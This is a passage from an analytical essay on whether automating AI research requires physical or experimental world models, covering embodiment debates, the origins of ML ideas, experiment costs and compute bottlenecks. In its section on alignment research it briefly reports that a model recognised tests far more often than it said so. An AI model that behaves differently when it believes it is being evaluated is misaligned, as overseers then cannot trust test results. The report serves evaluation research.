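Several replies appeared in August 2026. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer the counterexample of Max Planck, who introduced the idea of energy quanta in 1900. Classical physics gave every mode of vibration of the electromagnetic field the same average energy, *k*_B*T*, where *T* is temperature and *k*_B is a constant. The number of modes grows with the square of the frequency, so a hot object should radiate infinite energy. Planck assumed instead that matter exchanges energy in units of

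*E* = *hν*

where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a new constant. The average energy of a mode then becomes

*hν* / (exp(*hν* / *k*_B*T*) − 1)

This is close to the classical value at low frequencies and almost zero at high ones, so the total is finite. Planck derived this result by counting the ways to divide energy among oscillators, without relying on any imagined sensation.

The example counts against the claim about bodies. It is a weaker parallel to Einstein, because Balani and Panda follow the textbook story in which the infinity drove Planck to his idea. Most historians say Planck was instead trying to account for new measurements of infrared radiation that an earlier formula did not fit, so he had the error signal that Einstein lacked.

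Balani and Panda think a system will abandon a rule only if being wrong has bad physical consequences for it, and a trained language model faces none when it produces text. They cite tests in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was about equally uncertain on easy and hard physics tasks, although its accuracy dropped from 100 percent to 17 percent. But this shows only that the model was a poor judge of its own reliability. They also say they do not claim that the same requirement applies to mathematics or computer science.

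They report another reply from Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later found a different route to general relativity. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle, and derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction. This shows that the theory does not logically depend on the falling observer. It is weaker evidence about how the theory could have been discovered, since Feynman knew which equations he was looking for and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907.

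*Do It Like Darwin*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that a system with access to the published science could have arrived at Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, because all the necessary facts were already available. Darwin took the idea of slow change over immense periods from the geologist Charles Lyell, and he reasoned by analogy from the breeding of dogs and pigeons to selection by nature. Commenters replied that Darwin had collected much of his evidence himself on the voyage of the *Beagle*, and that the theory looks like the obvious fit to the earlier data only in hindsight. These objections are reasonable, and Darwin is a better example of how far analogy can go than of discovery from reading alone.

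Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, distinguishes the claim that a reasoner needs a body while it reasons from the claim that its concepts originally came from people with bodies. He rejects the first and accepts the second, which he considers harmless because language models already train on what those people wrote and drew. Scientific diagrams and notations, he writes, "were built by bodies; using them requires none." This also answers much of the worry that an automated researcher would need childhood experience with physical objects, provided that it can learn from text what people learned through that experience.

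Farmer proposes that a good representation can play the role that Zahavy assigns to bodily simulation. A contour map, for example, shows the shape of a hill to someone who has never climbed it. He describes an AI model that looked at a figure from research on gravitational waves, proposed that its central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. Farmer presents this as one possible counterexample to the claim that machines cannot do such things, not as evidence of general ability. Recognising that two known structures are the same is also easier than inventing a new one, although the equivalence principle was itself partly a recognition of this kind.

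Experiments on language models have so far tested only part of the jump. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested whether models can give up their usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out, and several could. But the experimenters supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to come up with his own. *The Socratic PAUSE* notes that the limit Zahavy proposed is still debated, partly because laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses that Google's Co-Scientist generated.

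These replies make it unlikely that every great scientific idea depends on imagining a bodily experience, but none of them shows a language model inventing something comparable to general relativity.

### The exception for mathematics and computing

Zahavy does not extend his argument to AI research. At the end of the paper, he says his proposal is "specifically tailored to the physical sciences", which study external material reality. He suggests that in mathematics or computer science, a thinker may simulate another kind of experience, such as exploring abstract spaces, or may aim for generality or simplicity. He still thinks these subjects require a jump.

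The paper later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the conference's abstract repeats the central claim word for word. The ICML version seems to keep the limit too, since *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) cites that version and quotes the sentence about abstract domains with its January wording.

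LeCun makes a similar exception for coding and mathematics. He tells Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that language models work well in these fields because manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning" there. He still expects that the models will never manage everyday common sense or planning. Gamble had little reason to exaggerate his concession about coding and mathematics, since her article is sympathetic to his approach and she writes that his company is in the portfolio of Zetta, an investment firm.

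Both exceptions cover the code in the research loop, but neither fully covers machine learning. A neural network is a program, but nobody can predict from its code alone how it will behave after training. Researchers have to find out by experiment, as physicists do and as Bergsma and colleagues did with their learning-rate schedule. So LeCun's reason for exempting coding, that the symbols are all there is to reason about, applies better to writing a training program than to predicting what the program will produce.

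Zahavy's version carries over to machine learning more easily. He wants a system that can simulate falling bodies in physics, and the equivalent in machine learning would be simulating a training run. A researcher who imagines removing a layer from a network and works out what would happen to its validation loss is doing something very like Einstein's thought experiment with the box. Einstein could do it because he had a good internal model of how objects fall, and the researcher needs a similarly good model of how networks train, which is a research world model. If Zahavy is right about the jump, his argument is a reason to want research world models, but it doesn't support the idea that an automated AI researcher needs to know what falling feels like.

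Machine learning also differs from the physics of 1907 in that researchers always have an error signal. Validation loss is never zero on real text, and it can almost always be lowered. But researchers can't learn from the loss where to look for an improvement, or whether they are measuring the wrong thing. Researchers developing an idea that would replace the usual measures of success might have to work without an error signal, as Einstein did.

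### Where machine learning's ideas came from

If physical experience mattered to machine learning, its influence should be easiest to see in the ideas researchers borrowed from physics or perception, several of which are famous.

Convolution came from the study of vision. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across an image, looking for the same pattern everywhere. For a single row of pixels *x* and weights *w*, the output at position *i* is

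*yᵢ* = Σₖ *wₖxᵢ₊ₖ*

An early ancestor of these networks was Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980. Fukushima based it on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular place, and others that respond to the same edge across a wider area. People are not aware of their own edge-detecting cells, so Fukushima could not have learned this from his own experience of seeing. The discovery required physical experiments on cats, but Fukushima could design his network from the published results.

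Sight may have helped researchers think of the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. But the assumption can be stated in one sentence, and a program can test it by shifting pictures and checking whether the correct labels change.

Momentum is a better candidate for felt experience, since everyone has seen a ball roll downhill. Ordinary training moves a network's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In a long, narrow valley this produces a slow zigzag from side to side. Boris Polyak's "heavy ball" method of 1964 adds a fraction *β* of the previous step:

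*xₜ₊₁* = *xₜ* − *η*∇*f*(*xₜ*) + *β*(*xₜ* − *xₜ₋₁*)

Here *x* stands for the parameters, *f* for the loss, ∇*f* for its slope and *η* for the learning rate. The sideways movements partly cancel while the movement along the valley builds up, as it would for a heavy ball.

The image of a rolling ball makes momentum easy to remember, but the important result is mathematical. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, let *κ* be the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. The number of training steps needed grows in proportion to *κ* without momentum, and to √*κ* with well-chosen momentum. If *κ* is 10,000, momentum reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100, which could not be learned from watching balls roll. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov used algebra to find a variant with stronger guarantees, and researchers spent decades looking for an intuitive explanation of why it works.

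Simulated annealing takes its name from metalworking, where slow cooling lets the atoms of a hot metal settle into an orderly arrangement. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the same principle to problems such as the layout of computer chips. Their program makes random changes to a solution. It always keeps improvements, and it keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

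exp(−Δ / *T*)

where *T* is an artificial temperature that falls as the search proceeds. Early on, the program can escape from mediocre solutions by accepting worse ones. Later it rarely does. The formula comes from statistical mechanics, and physicists had been using it in computer simulations since 1953. Knowing how hot metal looks or feels adds nothing to it.

Diffusion models, which generate images, have the most physical description of all. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed destroying an image gradually, as ink disperses in water, and training a network to reverse the process. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds random noise *ε*:

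*xₜ* = √(1 − *βₜ*) *xₜ₋₁* + √*βₜ* *ε*

where *βₜ* sets the amount of noise. Everyday experience is actually misleading here, because nobody has ever seen ink gather itself back into a drop. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues relied on a mathematical result that if the steps are small enough, the reverse process has the same simple form as the forward one. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method from statistics, by training a network to estimate which small changes would make a noisy image more probable. Like Feynman's route to general relativity, theirs shows that the physical starting point was optional, and unlike Feynman they were not trying to reconstruct a known answer.

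Other equally important ideas have no obvious connection to the physical world. Residual connections, for example, came from a surprising experimental result. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its own training data, although the deeper network could match the shallower one if its extra layers passed their input along unchanged. They guessed that training has difficulty finding this setting, so they made it the starting point. If a layer outputs *f*(*x*) + *x*, it only has to learn *f*(*x*) = 0 to leave its input unchanged. This reasoning from a surprising result to an explanation is what Peirce called abduction, and here it concerns only the behaviour of networks.

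Normalisation is an even stranger case. In the same year Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network using their average *μ* and spread *σ* over a group of training examples:

*x̂* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced batch normalization in 2015, believed that it helped by stopping the inputs of each layer from shifting during training. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reintroduced such shifts, and the method still helped. The original explanation was probably wrong, but the method spread because it improved measured results. In machine learning, an idea can succeed without the deep insight into nature that Zahavy admires in Einstein.

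For each borrowed idea, the written theory contained what the inventors needed. This evidence is limited to six well-known examples, and scientific papers record how researchers justified an idea more reliably than how they first thought of it. Polyak may well have pictured a ball, but a system that had read the equations of motion would have had access to the same mathematics.

The harder part may be realising which physical idea to borrow. Gangloff gives an example from pure mathematics, where Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy in the 1950s. Physicists had developed entropy to describe heat and gases, and the adapted version distinguished abstract systems that mathematicians had been unable to tell apart. Gangloff thinks that a world model with physical understanding might help AI make discoveries of this type. The AI could repeatedly change a simulated system, find a quantity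 that stays constant, and then use it elsewhere. This is the most plausible way in which a lack of physical understanding could hold back an automated AI researcher. It would matter mainly for physical ideas that nobody has written down yet, since the AI could learn the others by reading.

Language models can already do some of this kind of borrowing from text. *Do It Like Darwin* describes a Stanford paper, *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, in which a language model looks for problems with a similar structure in other fields. To predict how cells respond to a disturbance, the model took a method from economics that treats a population as a mixture of groups, because cells, like consumers, can respond differently to the same change. Adding this method to an existing predictor reduced the distance between predicted and real distributions from 1.65 to 0.13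 and left accuracy on other measures about the same. The result is modest next to Kolmogorov's, but the model found the analogy without any physical experience of cells or consumers.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics now offers much stronger evidence of discovery without a body. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof with several proof-checkers the next day.

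According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge's contribution came from mathematical judgement, and it would be hard to argue that it depended on his having a body.

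Two other results are closer to computing. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices would then take about *n*^2.25 operations. The best earlier methods needed about *n*^2.37, and many researchers had expected the answer to be *n*². Neural networks spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, although a better exponent may not save time at the sizes they use. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, using a research system that found the proof on the third day of a run.

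After these results, it is no longer credible that important discoveries in formal subjects require a physical world model. The matrix result also shows that an AI system can reach an answer most experts did not expect. But people had posed all three questions in advance, and in each case a computer or an expert could recognise a correct answer. Much of AI research is like this, including the search for a training recipe with a lower loss. Zahavy, however, was asking where a new set of assumptions comes from when nobody has asked for one.

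Gangloff made a similar distinction three months before the Riemann proof. He thinks AI systems are good at searching for an object of a known kind, such as a counterexample or a faster algorithm, and poor at inventing a new kind of object. His example of such invention is the work of Évariste Galois, who wanted to know why some equations of the fifth degree can be solved in terms of roots and others cannot. Galois answered by attaching a group of permutations to each equation, which led to group theory. Gangloff expects a new concept to be short and to make other results possible, whereas a counterexample tends to be long and useful only once. He admits that he would lose his bet if an AI system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful.

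Nobody can yet tell whether the Riemann proof contains a short and powerful new definition. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The length suggests a vast search through known techniques, but such a definition could still be somewhere in the 17 million lines.

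Gangloff's doubts about current systems have little to do with their lack of bodies, except where ideas are borrowed from science. One of his main examples is Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which laid the foundations of computer science. Turing started with a human clerk following written rules and turned the clerk into a mathematical object. The clerk was a physical person, but anyone could observe or read about what clerks do, and Gangloff remarks that language models have probably seen more records of mathematical practice than any mathematician has. He thinks they lack something that would make them pick out one of the many familiar activities in their training data as worth turning into a theory.

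## What doing research on a computer does and does not make easier

A computer can check a proof, but testing an idea in machine learning takes an experiment. When people say that AI research is easy to automate because it is digital, they tend to assume four things about those experiments:

- No hands: a researcher can carry out every action by typing commands.
- Automatic measurement: a program can score the result without a person judging it.
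- Low cost: an experiment is so quick and cheap that a researcher can run many, and learn from each before choosing the next.
- Self-containment: everything that affects the result is inside the computer.

Doing AI research on a computer guarantees only that the work doesn't require handling physical objects. The other properties vary from one kind of AI research to another.

| Kind of work | No hands | Automatic measurement | Low cost | Self-containment |
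|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a small model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A frontier training run | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Judging whether a model is helpful | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Robot learning | Only in simulation | Often | Only in simulation | No |
| Dealing with faulty chips | Not for repairs | Partly | Sometimes | No |

### From small models to faulty chips

Working on a computer helps most with tasks like tuning a small model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which a Claude model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A program times the new code and checks that it still works. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. An agent can do well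 on this task by trying one change after another, because it finds out quickly whether each one helped.

A frontier training run, which produces one of a company's most capable models, also requires no manual work, but it is far too expensive for trial and error. Such a run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The research group Epoch AI notes that companies therefore experiment on a smaller scale first, in what are often called "derisking runs". In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for a small fraction of R&D computing spending. For the Chinese company MiniMax, the estimate for 2025 was about 12 percent, excluding its Hailuo video models.

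Whether a chatbot's answer is helpful depends on what the user wanted. A developer can ask users, which is slow, or have another AI model grade the answers, which is fast but measures only the grader's opinion. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, similarly expects it to be harder to automate than capabilities research, because properties such as honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define and score. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that probes of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity detected such recognition in 29 percent of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1 percent.

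Robot learning is part of AI research, and here the critics are right that physical understanding matters. A researcher can train a robot's control program in simulation, but the real robot may fall because the floor is more slippery than the simulated one. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that the difficulty of obtaining real-world data severely limits robotics. An automated researcher in this field would benefit from a physical world model.

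Hardware can cause trouble even in research on language models. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and some of the chips fail. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) lists network and hardware problems among the things researchers have to investigate. One interviewee said that much of their work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention. A language model's training data may therefore contain little about this work.

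Agents can already solve some problems of this type. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. The cause was in the software. If a chip occasionally returns a wrong number, the code may be correct, and an agent has to think of running the same calculation on another chip. The agent can then stop using the bad chip, but a technician has to replace it.

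### What an experiment costs

Wang and colleagues published the computing time, in H100-hours, of the experiments they used to study research world models. One H100-hour is an hour's use of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in AI research. The table shows five of their nine research environments, with prices based on their assumed rate of $3 per H100-hour.

| Type of experiment | Experiments | H100-hours | Hours per experiment | Cost per experiment |
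|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings for running a finished model | 555 | 8,880 | 16 | $48 |
| Training a small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 480 | 8,572 | 18 | $54 |
| Further training on mathematics | 280 | 10,432 | 37 | $112 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 661 | 47,592 | 72 | $216 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 149 | 60,672 | 407 | $1,222 |
| All nine environments | 2,653 | 171,862 | 65 | $194 |

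Reinforcement learning made up 6 percent of the experiments but used 35 percent of the computing. Those experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, much larger than the others in the table except the one in the inference experiments. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts at a task, so the model has to generate a great many of them during training.

At these prices, trial and error is expensive. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments to find 20 useful changes, or one in 35. If the same success rate applied here, each useful change would cost about $1,700 for inference settings and about $43,000 for reinforcement learning. By comparison, Wang and colleagues paid about $6.30 to have a language model predict the results of 16 proposed experiments. Even an unreliable predictor could save money if it ruled out more bad ideas than good ones.

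Random variation adds to the cost, because one run may not be enough to tell whether a change helped. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the same reference model for mathematics 21 times, and its score varied with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.586 percentage points. Suppose a new recipe is equally noisy and improves the average score by *δ*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about

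*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

runs of each recipe. If the improvement is as large as the standard deviation, *n* is about 16. The 32 runs would take almost 1,200 H100-hours and cost about $3,600, all to confirm one improvement of 0.6 percentage points.

Digital experiments can therefore still take too much time or compute for trial and error to replace foresight. All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, for which a single mistaken run can waste months.

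### Whether more labour could replace computing

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast. A company would then have 900 times as much research labour, but its computing power for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate. Most said the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. Their estimates suggested that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. The most cautious researcher expected three years of progress to take two, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three.

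The researchers disagreed about how much they could gain by choosing experiments better. Two thought that better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10 to 15 percent, while two others expected them to at least double its speed. One researcher's instinct was that choosing almost optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". If that is right, a research world model would use only slightly less computing than a good human researcher, but an automated researcher would still need such a model to choose as well as the human does.

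Another way to use less computing power is to experiment on smaller models, but the results have to carry over to larger ones. One researcher warned that some techniques work only at large scale, such as generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Training on human feedback might likewise fail to improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on this. Using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is high, more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is zero, the scarcer input sets the limit:

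research output = min(labour, computing)

with each input in suitable units. A company short of computing would then gain nothing from having 900 times as much labour. In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, labour and computing were strong substitutes. In a second model, which allowed for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was about zero.

Chan and colleagues think more data is needed to settle the question. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research might improve these methods. Automated researchers might get around the shortage this way, but they would have to become better at prediction.

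### Which parts of the work resist automation

Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an Epoch AI study published in August 2024. The six kinds of research work that Toner and colleagues cite come from this study. All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. They thought creating hypotheses and analysing results would be harder to automate, because these tasks require new ideas and deeper reasoning.

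Three of them also named computing power as a possible obstacle, but for a different reason from the one in Forethought's interviews. They thought running the agents might take so much computing power that companies would rather use it for experiments and larger models.

Progress in coding has since overtaken the more pessimistic forecasts. One of Owen's interviewees considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

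The distinction between carrying out experiments and choosing them has lasted better. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and executing them, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two thought AI systems could easily produce many ideas but would have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad. Computing came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in 5.

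In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. This is weak evidence that agents are bad at planning, because a plan can be short, and Owen's interviewees described choosing a hypothesis as vital but quick. A more informative finding is that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

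By August 2026, each OpenAI researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing capacity had also grown greatly, so agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI still describes computing capacity as a limit on progress and expects that it may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

### Whether a laboratory can improve without the outside world

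Automatic measurement also carries the risk that a score will improve while the thing it is supposed to measure does not. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this will prevent automated AI research from quickly producing a system that is superhuman at everything:

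1. AI systems become good at the things they practise.
2. AI companies lack the data for their systems to practise most kinds of work. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating, for example, but few complete records of how people did it.
3. Learning more from each example would not help where there are no examples.
4. Simulation cannot fill the gap. Automated researchers could not check a simulation of work they do not yet understand, and some of the necessary facts, such as what customers will choose to buy, do not exist until the customers choose.
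5. So AI systems will become good at most work only when companies use them throughout the economy.

Reed expects that a data centre of automated researchers cut off from the economy would keep raising its benchmark scores without much improvement in real abilities. His argument is convincing for jobs such as running a restaurant, where the customers decide what counts as success. It is less convincing as a claim about the limits of learning in general, because people often apply what they learned in one job to another, and AI systems may become better at this.

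But the argument doesn't show that AI research itself will be hard to automate, because Reed is asking what would happen after it is automated. He also makes an exception for coding, because a program's text is the work itself, not a description of it. In a footnote he adds that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. Both exceptions cover much of AI research. A company that wants a model to be better at research can give it research to do and see whether the experiments succeed.

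One of Reed's examples shows that the exception for coding has limits. The people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known programming benchmark. A program can pass every test and still be badly written or hard to build on. Chan and colleagues also warn that systems that do well on benchmarks may not make real work more productive.

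For AI research, the best reply to Reed comes from Chan and colleagues. They argue that agents can change an AI system, observe the result and identify which changes speed up their own progress, while researchers in fields such as biology may have to wait for slower and noisier results. The company also employs the programmers who would reject a bad solution, so their judgement is available too. This reply works when the goal is faster training or better research tools, but not when the company needs to find out whether its next model will give good medical advice.

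AI research has its own shortage of real-world signal, because results on small models may not hold for larger ones. Anthropic reports that a method its automated researchers developed on small models did not transfer cleanly to its production models. Discovering this required a test at full scale, but no customers. For much of AI research, the "real world" that a benchmark may fail to represent is a larger training run, which a laboratory can do only as often as it can afford to.

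### The physical world as a computer

*The Physical World is the Hidden Compute* (D'Souza, 2026) argues more broadly that experiments give scientists answers they would otherwise have to compute. When a chemist mixes two substances, they react and the chemist measures what happens, so nobody has to calculate how every electron will move. D'Souza calls this implicit computation by the physical world. An AI system without a laboratory has to simulate the reaction instead, which can take an enormous amount of computation, and any mistaken assumptions in the simulation will limit what the system can discover.

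D'Souza places machine learning, along with coding and theorem proving, close to what he calls "computationally native science", where an automated system can generate and test ideas by itself. He thinks progress in biology, medicine, robotics and much of chemistry depends on new data from the world, and that AI systems in those fields will need instruments, robots and human experts.

This classification is right about access, because an agent with a computing budget can train a neural network itself, which is a real experiment rather than a simulation of one. A chemist's computer model might leave out something that happens in the flask, whereas a training run includes everything that affects that particular network. Researchers risk a similar omission only when they use a small network to predict the behaviour of a large one.

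Even so, D'Souza's idea of implicit computation also describes machine learning quite well, since researchers run code to get an answer they could not have worked out by reading it. The difference is that they have to supply the computing power for every step. A research world model is a substitute that needs less computation, but it has the same weakness as D'Souza's simulations. If it wrongly predicts that an unusual idea will fail, the researcher may never run the experiment that would correct it.

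## Experimental intuition as a predictive model

Good researchers can often predict roughly how an experiment will turn out, which lets them skip some experiments. This ability is called experimental intuition. If an automated researcher needs it too, then it needs a world model, though one that covers training runs instead of physical objects.

### A world model of training

Ziming Liu makes the most direct case for such a model in *AI4AI Needs Its Own "World Model"* (2026), where "AI4AI" means using AI to improve AI. Liu thinks research agents can already produce papers of average quality, but that people still struggle to judge what those papers are worth or to use their ideas in real systems. He disagrees, at least for now, with optimists who believe that language alone will be enough for AI4AI. He accepts that people can eventually express everything in language, including intuition.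 But physics took centuries to develop a mature scientific language, and when he wrote, ChatGPT had been out for only three years. Nobody yet has a comparable language for how neural networks train, so a system that has read everything will still lack much of what the best researchers know.

Liu expects a world model to predict the future, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened under other conditions. His physical example is predicting how a ball's path would change if gravity were twice as strong, and his equivalent for AI research is predicting how the training curve would change if the researcher doubled the learning rate. More formally, he wants a map from a model's configuration (including the network's design, its data, and settings such as the learning rate) to its training dynamics (how the loss and other measurements change during training).

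Even the simplest case shows why this map is hard to guess. Suppose a model has one parameter *x* and a bowl-shaped loss ½*kx*², where *k* is the curvature. Each training step multiplies *x* by

1 − *ηk*

where *η* is the learning rate. If *ηk* is 0.5, the distance to the minimum halves at every step. Doubling the learning rate takes the model to the minimum in a single step. Doubling it again makes *x* jump from side to side forever, and at any higher rate the jumps grow without limit. So the same change can be excellent or disastrous, depending on the starting point. A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and the curvatures change during training, so researchers have to learn most of the map from experience.

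According to Liu, even the best human researchers have learned experimental intuition poorly, partly because they usually stay in a single subfield. He once argued with a friend in computer vision about a trick that had improved performance in every case the friend had seen. Liu suspected that it might hurt performance in language processing, and it did when the friend tried it there. Liu also thinks people run too few experiments. He considers three to five a day productive, and researchers often run the largest experiments only once. At five a day and 250 working days a year, a researcher would see 12,500 results in a decade, a tiny amount of training data by the standards of language models.

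Liu's remedy is to practise on toy models, which are networks and datasets small enough to run in large numbers with little compute. They would serve the same purpose as simulated data in robotics. At first he picked toy datasets and toy models at random and watched what happened, with no particular goal. He is now exploring a setup in which an agent chooses the toy model, runs the experiments and looks for interesting phenomena, while he interprets them and suggests what to study next. Eventually he wants software that generates toy models.

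Liu acknowledges that toy models may be unrealistic. This is a serious problem for his plan, because some methods work only at large scale and others stop working there. The essay also contains no measurements, so it is best read as an experienced researcher's hypothesis. His objection to language is narrower than it sounds, because on his account language models mainly lack the results of enough experiments. Records of experiments are text, and a language model can read thousands of them.

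### Interns and yolo runs

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes a senior researcher who turned down experiments that their intern had been suggesting for months. He heard the story from the intern, and he attributes the supervisor's foresight to years of experimenting on models. He also asked colleagues how much computing power researchers could save by avoiding trivial bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the most informative ones. They agreed that most projects could use 3 to 10 times less, although this figure combines the savings from good predictions with those from careful programming.

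The anecdote is limited evidence because if the supervisor turned down an experiment, nobody found out whether the prediction was right. Cases where researchers committed to a large run based on their intuition are better evidence.

In what Jason Wei calls a "yolo run", from "you only live once", a researcher builds an ambitious new model without first testing most of its parts, and relies on intuition to choose the settings and anticipate problems. Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* (2024) quotes his description in full. The traditional advice is to change one thing at a time, which is reliable but slow. A single bad setting can ruin a yolo run, but Wei several times saw people at OpenAI succeed on the first or second try and produce a model that beat all earlier ones. He guessed that they had built up their intuition over decades of experiments, and he considered them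 10 to 100 times as valuable as other researchers.

Small differences in intuition could matter a lot because a run can depend on many choices. If a run succeeds only when 12 choices are all acceptable, a researcher who gets each one right 80 percent of the time will succeed in about 7 percent of runs (0.8¹²). At 95 percent per choice, the success rate is 54 percent.

Yi Tay, the chief scientist of the startup Reka, turned to yolo runs out of necessity. A large company can test recipes on models with 1, then 8, then 64 billion parameters, keeping the winners at each stage. Reka had three to five people on this kind of training and too little computing power to do this. Tay says they needed only a very small number of short test runs to reach a strong 21-billion-parameter model. These stories come from people who remember the successes, and nobody seems to have counted the yolo runs that failed.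 Still, they show that skilled people can sometimes make many untested choices at once and get them right.

Wei's later remarks suggest that experimental intuition depends on knowing the particular system and on having seen many results. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, he mentions a researcher who might do better yolo runs than he does because they built the codebase. Wei also spent a month separately testing each choice he had made by intuition in an earlier project, and says he learned a lot about which methods work.

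### The definition

The formal definition of a research world model has a place for both kinds of knowledge. Wang and colleagues begin with the experiment itself. Running intervention *a* in environment *E* produces a final state *s*, which includes the trained model. Because training involves chance, *s* is a random draw:

*s* ~ *E*(· | *a*)

An evaluation then turns *s* into the gain *g*. Since the gain can differ from one run to the next, the research world model *M* aims at its median:

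*ĝ* = *M*(*E*, *a*, *H*) ≈ median of *g*

Each entry in the record *H* gives an environment, an intervention and the measured gain, and the entries may come from other environments. Liu's friend had a long *H* from computer vision but failed to allow for a change in *E*.

The choice of the median matters when results are lopsided. Suppose four of five runs of the same intervention gain 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 points, and the fifth collapses and loses 20. The mean is −3.6 and the median is 0.5. The median is a better guide to a typical run, but it hides the risk of collapse, which a company would want to know about before a three-month training run. It can also undervalue long shots. If a model assigns an idea a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough and predicts slight harm otherwise, its median prediction is slight harm. Wei says AI researchers can have dozens of failed projects and still succeed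 through one important result every few years. A predictor of medians could steer a researcher away from the projects that might produce such a result.

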